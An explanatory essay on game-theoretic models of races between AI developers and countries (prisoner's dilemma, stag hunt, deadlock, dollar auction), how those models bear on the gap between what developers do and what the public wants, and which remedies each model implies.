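# Human coordination failures as an analogy for the gap between AI developers and the public

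## What is being compared

A coordination failure is an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another they could have reached by acting together. Arms races, overfishing and price wars are the usual examples. Many writers on artificial intelligence now add AI development. They argue that the frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models at any given time (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), build faster than any of them would choose because each would lose out by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in those terms. Writers often also use the comparison to explain why developers do things that the wider public does not want. It may fail to explain this even if it describes the companies' position well.

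For example, two companies might each have a new model ready but want three more months to test it. If each expects its rival to release at once, and thinks it would lose customers and investors by waiting alone, both release now.

The case is invented, but parts of it have happened. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February. A shared launch date does not show that either company had wanted longer to test. Anthropic's policy change that month is more relevant. The law firm Cravath (2026) noted that, unless Anthropic believed it was well ahead of its rivals, it was no longer committed to holding back, on its own, some research it thought might be dangerous. Still, the pressure does not rule out every pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI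 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its work on its own in August 2026, while Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for such a pause.

The companies' customers, and everyone else who will live with the model's effects, might share the companies' coordination problem or might be bystanders to it. The companies would both be better off if each could rely on the other to wait, but people outside the companies have no comparable promise to make to anyone. They also may not care which company wins. A 2023 essay in TIME observed that it may not matter much to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors might care a great deal. Nor would people outside necessarily choose a three-month delay, since some customers would like the model today and some people would like it never to be released.

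### Three ways to rank four outcomes

How the two companies rank the four possible outcomes determines whether even they are in a trap. Game theorists write these rankings as a table. In the table below, company A picks a row and company B picks a column. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (here, releasing now) whatever the other does, though both would rather both cooperate than both defect.

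| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by releasing and 2 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. So A releases, B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row. The players did not defect throughout, and John Nash pointed out that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single one. The encyclopedia also notes that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting (here, releasing) is best. In a true prisoner's dilemma, A would release even if it were certain that B would wait, so more trust between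 the two companies would change nothing.

Suppose the payoff for releasing alone drops from 3 to 1, perhaps because customers reward an untested product less than the companies had feared.

| Stag hunt | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A releases | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect otherwise. The name comes from hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit. If A expects B to wait, A waits. If A has doubts, releasing is the safe course, and B, who can guess at those doubts, has a reason to release too.

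For the last table, go back to the prisoner's dilemma and swap the payoffs for waiting together and releasing together.

| Deadlock | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a deadlock, both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Two AI companies in a deadlock both release early and are content with that outcome, so they haven't missed an agreement to wait that both would have preferred. Outsiders would see the same two early releases in a prisoner's dilemma. The cases differ only in the companies' preferences, which outsiders mostly learn about from the companies themselves.

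Economists would call only the stag hunt a coordination failure. Howitt explains in *Coordination Failures* (2001) how the term narrowed. It used to describe depressions, when factories stood idle while people willing to work in them had no jobs. After Cooper and John's *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (1988), it came to mean a situation with several equilibria, some often better for everyone than others. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. The economist Jean-Robert Tyran, whose numbers the stag hunt table uses, writes in *Coordination Failure* that these failures come from uncertainty about what others will do and involve no conflict of interest. He classes the prisoner's dilemma separately, as a cooperation problem. Writers on AI use the term more loosely. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) has "coordination failures"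 in its subtitle but derives a game in which the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate. The definition at the start of this section follows the looser usage, which includes both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt but excludes deadlock.

Using "coordination failure" loosely does little harm if readers remember that the remedies differ. In a stag hunt, each company needs a way to verify that the other is waiting. In a prisoner's dilemma, there also has to be a penalty for not waiting. In a deadlock, the companies don't want an agreement, so only an outsider could slow them down.

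There is no settled view of which game fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once the players think catastrophe is likely enough or bad enough relative to the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across the board) as a prisoner's dilemma, then denies that racing is in the racer's own interest.

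Deadlock deserves more attention than it gets. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Each round on its own is a deadlock, and the game becomes a dilemma only because unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two always-safe players can expect 59 each, and two always-unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so the safe pair does better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. In this game, the disaster falls on the player who ran the risk. If it fell on somebody else, it would not reduce the players' payoffs, and the game would remain a deadlock.

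### People with no row in the table

The neighbours are not players in any of the three two-player tables. The effects on them are externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people who did not choose it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, add that these people are not compensated. Their examples include surveillance, systems that manipulate consumers, and AI that displaces workers and pushes down wages. Externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits society far more than it earns its developer. Korinek and Balwit want decisions to take account of the costs and benefits to others, but they do not want every externality reduced to zero.

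A coordination failure among companies and an externality on the public can each occur without the other. Korinek and Balwit describe two large corporations with rival AI systems, where each improvement by one takes market share from the other. The corporations hurt each other, but society mostly approves as long as consumers benefit and nobody breaks the law. Sellers in a price war would likewise love to escape it, while buyers hope it continues. In the reverse case, two companies are in a deadlock where both are happy to race, and people who have no say bear the risk.

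By the loose definition, the public and the companies are in a coordination failure with each other if they are missing a bargain that would make everyone happier. In principle, the neighbours could pay both companies to wait. But a treaty among developers would not supply this bargain, which is between developers and the public.

The developer–public gap is the difference between how AI developers act and what the people affected would choose. It is easily confused with AI alignment, the better-known problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. Korinek and Balwit divide that problem according to whose goals are at stake. A system has direct alignment if it serves the goals of its operator, their word for whoever creates, runs and controls it. It has social alignment if it serves the broader goals of society, counting everyone it affects. In their first example, Ted builds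 a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias, but the program is biased anyway because names and addresses carry the same information. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted did not get what he wanted. In their second, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarizing them, and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system does what Mark wanted but not what serves society.

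The developer–public gap concerns the goals of operators, the people in Mark's position. Progress on direct alignment could leave the gap unchanged, or widen it by giving operators better tools to pursue the goals they already had. Korinek and Balwit mention that the gap could close by itself if the operator were a perfect altruist. They add that an altruist who misreads what society wants becomes a kind of dictator.

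The phrase "what the people affected would choose" is hard to apply because those people disagree. Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking. Society may agree that A is better than B and better than C without agreeing on how B compares with C, and an operator acts against society only when it goes against the agreed part of the ranking. They expect near-universal agreement on basic safety measures to avoid human extinction, for instance. So the gap is well defined on some questions and hardly defined on others. The pace of development falls somewhere in between, because polls indicate that most people want it to be slower but not how much slower. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly.

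### The argument, and how to judge it

The comparison between AI development and older human failures amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Rivals in arms races, shared fisheries and other commons, and zero-sum contests (where one side's gain is the other's loss) reach results that they all dislike.
2. AI developers face the same incentives.
3. This is why AI developers act against the public's wishes.
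4. So the remedies that worked in the older cases should work for AI.

People in the industry say much of this themselves. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by the end of July 2026. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, short of stopping. In the text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In early June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had already appealed to older remedies. They called for a coordinated slowdown or pause across countries, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. DigiconAsia reported that they framed this as a kind of arms control problem, with labs in different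 countries acting together under common rules. The claim that rivalry explains the conflict with the public tends to turn up in conversation. When the philosophy teacher's students grasp the argument that AI could kill everyone, they ask why anyone is still building it, and the stock answer is that if we don't, our rivals will.

If AI developers are caught in a coordination trap, it follows that they reach results they themselves dislike. Linking this to the public's wishes requires assuming that developers, once free of the trap, would do what the public wants. Perhaps they would, but for AI that assumption needs evidence. It is nearly harmless in a fishing village, because the people who overfish are the people who go hungry.

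Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between a source (here, cases such as arms races and fisheries) and a target (AI development) and concludes that the target shares some further feature of the source. Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. Bartha repeats an example from Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same color as" among swans behaves, logically, just like "is congruent with" among line segments, yet it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one color do. This mistake is easy to make with payoff tables, because almost any rivalry will fit into a two-by-two table if one picks the numbers. The fit alone is no evidence that two rivalries have the same causes.

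Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, also required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the source, to the feature one wants to carry over, and that the target not lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, with great success. By Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, since conservation was central to the fluid theory. Bartha thinks this standard is on the right track but too strict, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the source between the similarities and the feature to be carried over, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

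Judged like this, some of the four steps can hold while others fail. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post by act65 (2025), argues that overfishing and climate change become easier to solve with time, because the damage accumulates until cooperation is visibly worthwhile, and that AGI will not allow such learning. If that is correct, it counts against carrying over the remedies but does not affect the description of developers' incentives. The post also identifies a mismatch between the players and humanity in the payoffs themselves. This is a worse problem for the analogy because it breaks the link between the companies' trap and the public's complaint.

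Bartha also warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched, with people arranging the data to fit it. The essay in TIME made a similar complaint about AI, that talk of an arms race strengthens the story that researchers and investors have to pursue their own interests. The analogy could still be true, but the people who repeat it most are also the people it excuses, so it should not be accepted on their word alone.

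### One developer instead of several

The single-developer test is a thought experiment that helps to separate the two kinds of conflict. The question is how much of the developer–public gap would remain if all developers merged into one, with the same owners, staff and beliefs as before. The rivalry part of the gap would disappear, because it exists only when developers cannot bind one another. The rest is the interest part, which comes from differences in what developers and the public gain, fear or believe.

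In the invented case, the merged company waits the three months that both of its halves wanted. If the neighbours also wanted three months, rivalry caused the whole gap and the analogy explains it. If they wanted two years, the merger has closed an eighth of the gap. For a customer who wanted the model today, the merger has created a gap that competition had prevented.

The test also separates reasons that people usually list together. Axios named two large obstacles to a slowdown: the fear of ceding the frontier to China, and the money, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to hopes for AI. The fear of China is a matter of rivalry, so it goes away if the merger includes Chinese developers, but not if it includes only American companies. Much of the financial pressure would remain, because a single world developer would have the same data centers to pay for and the same shareholders waiting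 for a return.

The merger is only a thought experiment, and using it doesn't mean endorsing a real one. A real monopoly could charge what it liked and would hold an alarming amount of power. The two parts of the gap are also not perfectly separate, because years of racing may have shaped what developers believe, by driving out the cautious or by leading those who stayed to think that speed is safe. Those beliefs would survive the merger and count as interest, even though rivalry produced them. Nobody can run the test in practice, and a developer risks little by saying it would wait if its rivals did while those rivals are still there.

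## Races that trade safety for speed

The second step of the argument is that AI developers face the same incentives as rivals in an arms race or fishers in an overfished sea. Since 2013, several groups of researchers have modeled these incentives as different games. They disagree mostly about how much a disaster would harm the players and how much the players would lose by waiting.

### Skimping in order to win

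*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later papers repeatedly discuss, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

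A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then reason alike and choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team's own AI is worth s on average and a rival's is worth s(1 − e). The expected gain from lowering safety is therefore εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if this team wins, which has probability 1/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and teams take full precautions if μ is at least en.

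More teams and more enmity between them both reduce safety. A larger μ, meaning that capability matters more in deciding who wins, increases safety because teams gain little by skimping on precautions. As μ approaches zero, teams drop their precautions altogether.

The surprising result concerns information. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weak teams gamble. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below the leader's by the full size of the lead, and at that level it is no longer worth doing. A leader with a narrow lead therefore keeps almost no safety. Putting μ = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

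| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

However, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the chance of disaster is 73% if each team knows every team's capability and 82% if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

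In this model, the only downside of precautions is that they lower a team's chance of winning. A team without rivals would therefore choose total safety, so rivalry accounts for all of the danger. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence that a real developer without rivals would be so careful.

### Seeing a rival and answering it

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, to anything between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a constant speed g below 1. Whenever the leading firm is past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

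What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is, which can be summarized as a single rate of disaster per unit of time. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Below a rate of 0.5, which is (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last, and both firms prefer racing anyway. This is a deadlock, as in the single rounds of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable and the firms prefer pacing, so the game is effectively a stag hunt. Above 1, which is (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

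Fudenberg and Koh then hide the firms' internal models for a fixed time before release, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. At moderate risk, a long enough delay in effect turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because pacing collapses even though both firms would still prefer pacing.

More information therefore makes this race safer, although it made the earlier one more dangerous. The results are compatible because the teams in the older model use information to decide how much to gamble, while these firms use it to catch each other cheating. Real developers could do both. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory whose warning about a dangerous capability also reveals its progress to a competitor. Some warnings make the competitor speed up. But if the laboratory benefits from warning people only by lowering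 the chance of a shared accident, the warnings it chooses to give must lower that chance overall.

### Two countries and a shortcut

RAND, where Flood and Dresher first ran the prisoner's dilemma, has also published a model of the race between states. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries one choice each. A country can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will get there first. The model has four symbols:

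- A is the payoff to the country that gets there first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets there first if the other accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance.
- c is the cost of a riskier AGI, and both countries pay all of it if either one accelerates.

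A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The higher chance adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, and accelerating subtracts c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. A lone accelerator expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 before paying c, and the country it leaves behind expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. When both choose the same pace, each expects 6. Taking off c wherever anyone accelerates gives:

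| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| The other accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |

With c = 1, a country does better by accelerating whether or not the other does (7 beats 6, and 5 beats 3), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, it does better to stay at the baseline if the other does (6 beats 5) and to accelerate if the other accelerates (3 beats 1). This is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call by the broader name "coordination game".

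The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a country suffers the full c if its rival accelerates, whether or not it accelerates too. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will therefore always do the same, even if c is a million. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. The second assumption is that the countries lose nothing by going slowly together, which rules out a deadlock. Someone who thinks slower progress means years without new medicines would lower the 6 for staying at baseline. If it fell below 5 in the c = 1 column, both countries would prefer racing together.

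Repeated play can sustain cooperation when the countries don't know how many rounds there will be, because patient players can threaten to punish anyone who breaks the bargain. If they know the number, each defects in the final round, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start. AGI complicates the threat because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore introduce p, the chance that a round passes without AGI, and let countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in such rounds. One way to punish is the "grim trigger", where both countries stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good.

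If interim returns are zero and c is still 1, a country that honors the bargain expects 6. A country that breaks it races alone for one round and then faces a permanent race, for an expected total of 5 + 2(1 − p). This is 5.2 when p is 0.9, which is worse than cooperating, and 6.5 when p is 0.25, which is better. So cooperation can survive in a game that would be a prisoner's dilemma if played once, provided that AGI is more likely than not to be further away than the next round. Interim returns make cooperation easier to sustain if steady development yields more than mutual racing in the meantime, and harder if a lone accelerator can profit quickly.

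The model keeps p fixed. If p falls as AGI comes closer, the threat of punishment weakens just when there is most to gain from cheating, and countries that foresee this have less reason to keep the bargain earlier. Punishment also depends on each country noticing that the other has accelerated.

### How likely doom has to be

The philosophy teacher's forum post replaces the fixed cost c with a probability. If neither side builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets W and the other gets −W. If control fails, both get D, a large negative number representing doom.

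If P is the chance of doom, a side that builds alone expects (1 − P)W − P|D|, where W is the payoff from winning and D is the payoff from doom. When P is greater than W/(W + |D|), this is less than the 0 it would get if neither side built, and the game is a stag hunt. Below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It is 1% if doom is 99 times as bad, and 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good.

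The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because it compares building alone with nobody building, and a country can't come second in either case. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a reason for the United States to race if China is racing, but not to break a pause that China is keeping. In the RAND game, the gap between first and second place does matter, because somebody always builds AGI and a careful country may still come second. How much the fear of losing matters therefore depends on whether cooperating means not building AGI at all or building it carefully.

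The argument has several other assumptions:

- Only the winner's system matters. If it is under control, it prevents any dangerous successor, and if it isn't, nobody can stop it. If a loser's uncontrolled system could also cause doom, pausing would be the best choice at high values of P even against a rival that builds.
- Both sides agree on P and on how bad doom is, and a race between them is an even contest.
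- P is the same whether one side builds or both do, so haste adds no danger. Dropping this assumption would make mutual racing worse without moving the threshold.
- Nobody loses anything by going without superintelligence.

The post concedes that if losing is less bad than winning is good, the game becomes a deadlock at very low values of P.

The ratio of |D| to W is the hardest part to estimate, and it may differ from person to person. The teacher thinks nine to one is conservative, since doom probably means extinction. A reader replied that superintelligence could let the person in charge live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who feels that way might put W close to |D|, and would then want to build alone at any risk below about 50%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. By the post's formula,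 someone who believes the chance is 10% is in a stag hunt only if they consider doom more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

### What the stag hunts disagree about

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by granting what supporters of a race believe. Suppose that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. A system that could overpower a rival's army could also overpower its maker if it escaped control. Rivals would have reason to attack the data centers before it was finished. The few people who controlled it could seize power at home. States should therefore prefer joint restraint to racing alone, and race only if they think others will. The authors call this stag hunt a trust dilemma. Their example gives each side 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, with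 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state that held back. (The printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round for the game in the text.)

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing one payoff at a time. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. To account for the dangers of a race, they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a stag hunt.

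Risk alone never changes the game in these tables, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract it only when both sides race. In *The Manhattan Trap* and the forum post, a lone racer runs the risk as well. If most of the danger comes from the technology itself, that approach is better, since a lone racer would be building the same machine. If most of it comes from haste under pressure, a lone racer might be able to slow down near the end, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to treat that case separately. In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI was under way, arguing that governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. They warned that a country that races because it assumes its rival is racing may make the assumption true.

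Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in capability between the two states and uncertainty about what it takes to win. A state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races, which carries a 15% chance of losing control if that state wins. They measure the cost of lost control in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of uncertainty they plot, their formulas give these results:

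| Cost of losing control, relative to a safe win | What is stable | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race | Trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to secure a win. A gap in capability produces a fourth case, called Subversion. If one state would win 88% of the time at equal effort, and the harm from losing control is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Agreeing that the risk is serious doesn't help, because the two states already agree about the catastrophe and differ only in how much they gain by racing.

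With a 15% chance of doom, the forum post's formula makes a mutual pause stable only if doom is at least about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues require a ratio of only 1.6, because a state in their model can pause and still win later, so it gives up less by pausing. They think leaders are coming to see doom as worse, and cite expert warnings, polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is fair evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't establish which row of the table any leader is in, and they grant that the room for a moratorium currently looks small.

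Some modelers still arrive at a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives one by assuming that states value relative capability over safety. Each state's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive measure of rivalry. Because this payoff leaves out safety, pausing alone always looks like a loss. If ψ is below 1, the formula produces a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because two states that race equally fast both end up with higher payoffs than before.

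### From penalties to assurance

Under the second step of the argument, then, AI could resemble more than one human failure. People who think the risk is small compared with the prize will see a prisoner's dilemma, or a deadlock if they think waiting is harmful, while those who think the risk is large will see a stag hunt. They can agree on every fact about chips, laboratories and rival governments and still disagree about which game it is, because that depends on how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

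As the players see more risk, a treaty depends less on penalties and more on assurance, meaning good enough evidence that the other side is holding back. Katzke and Futerman argue that this evidence could be far from perfect and still suffice, and that satellites could spot the huge data centers a superintelligence project would need.

How good the evidence must be depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. With the final numbers in *Against racing to AGI*, the figure is 33%. In the RAND game with c = 3, it is 67%. The payoffs are illustrative, so none of these percentages is an estimate of what a real treaty would need. But they show that verification may need to be strict even if the race is a stag hunt.

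Assurance also fails if the two sides judge the risk differently. Suppose one country believes c is 3 and the other believes it is 1, with the rest of the RAND example unchanged. The less worried country accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried one knows this and accelerates too, since a payoff of 3 is better than 1. Inspections would only confirm that its rival was racing. To stop the race, it would have to change its rival's mind about the danger or penalize it for racing. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues put heavy weight on a shared assessment of the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both verification and enforcement, especially if the temptation to race is stronger than they suppose.

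### A common rule without the public

The players in these games are teams, firms or countries. The public has no move, and other people's losses count only if a player happens to care about them.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and that China would then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A state that regards domination by China as no better than extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that from humanity's perspective, human survival matters more than American national security. People in Brazil or Indonesia would face the 10% risk without a comparable stake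 in which superpower wins.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to a firm only through its lost profits, and note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted losses to society. The firms in their model may therefore prefer to race in some conditions where everyone else would want them to stop.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to measuring the effect of rivalry. Gan models laboratories that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and compares a race with a common rule that sets the same research share for all. In the race, three laboratories get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. These figures illustrate a mechanism rather than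 forecast outcomes, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of the competition to reproduce that speed.

Gan's laboratories race for two reasons. Getting ahead improves their odds of winning a commercial prize, and each laboratory bears only a third of the danger its speed creates for the group. If the prize no longer rewards speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If instead each laboratory has to take into account all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%. The two causes multiply each other, so there is no unique way to divide the effect between them. If we average the results of removing them in either order, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference between the race and the common rule.

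Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect. In Gan's model, when every laboratory's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the laboratories respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less than the same restraint by all.

Gan's common rule is close to the single-developer test because it maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff. Gan points out that it leaves out benefits to customers and losses to anyone outside the laboratories. The drop from 75% to 6% therefore illustrates the rivalry part of the developer–public gap. The model does not measure the interest part, and even its direction is unclear. People who would die in the catastrophe might find 6% far too high, while a patient waiting for a treatment might find 69 months far too long.

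## Zero-sum contests and who gains from them

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two friends play poker for money. Two players in a strictly zero-sum contest can't suffer a coordination failure, because no outcome is worse than another for both of them. When people arguing about AI call a contest zero-sum, it usually has a fixed prize that the contestants spend resources competing for. Suppose two people apply for one job and each spends $1,000 on interview coaching. If the coaching helps them equally, each still has an even chance of getting the job, and both are $1,000 poorer. This is positional competition, in which success depends on one's rank relative to others. Both applicants would be better off if neither hired a coach, but the coach would be worse off.

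### Paying more than a dollar for a dollar

The economist Martin Shubik gave the best-known example in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, with bids rising in steps of five cents, but the losers must also pay their highest bids. Once one person has bid 50 cents and another has bid 55, the auctioneer is sure to collect at least $1.05.

Bidding in a dollar auction can go past $1. In an example from Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), A has bid 95 cents and B has bid $1. A loses 95 cents by quitting, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. So A bids again, and B has the same reason to bid $1.10. Shubik recommended playing the game at parties, when people are less inclined to calculate.

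Shubik conjectured that even rational bidders would pay more than the prize was worth. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that on average they would not. In one equilibrium, the bidder who is behind raises the bid with 90% probability each time. Retaking the lead costs that bidder another 10 cents and brings a 10% chance of the rival giving up the dollar. That chance is worth 10 cents on average, so bidding and quitting are equally good. If two bidders play this way from bids of 5 and 10 cents, there is about a 39% chance that they will pay more than a dollar between them, and about a 14% chance that the winning bid alone will exceed a dollar.

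The auction has other equilibria. In the best one for the bidders, somebody bids 5 cents and nobody challenges, because a challenger would expect a long, unprofitable duel. The winner keeps 95 cents. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the overbidding seen in classrooms may be a failure to coordinate on a good equilibrium rather than a sign that people are irrational.

Like a bidder in a dollar auction, an AI company that comes second still has to pay for its data centers, and one that has fallen behind can try to leap ahead with its next model. But the losing bidder gets nothing for its money, while the second-best AI company still has a model to sell. Higher bids also don't increase the auction's prize, whereas spending on AI can make the prize larger by producing models that do more useful work.

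### What competitors give up

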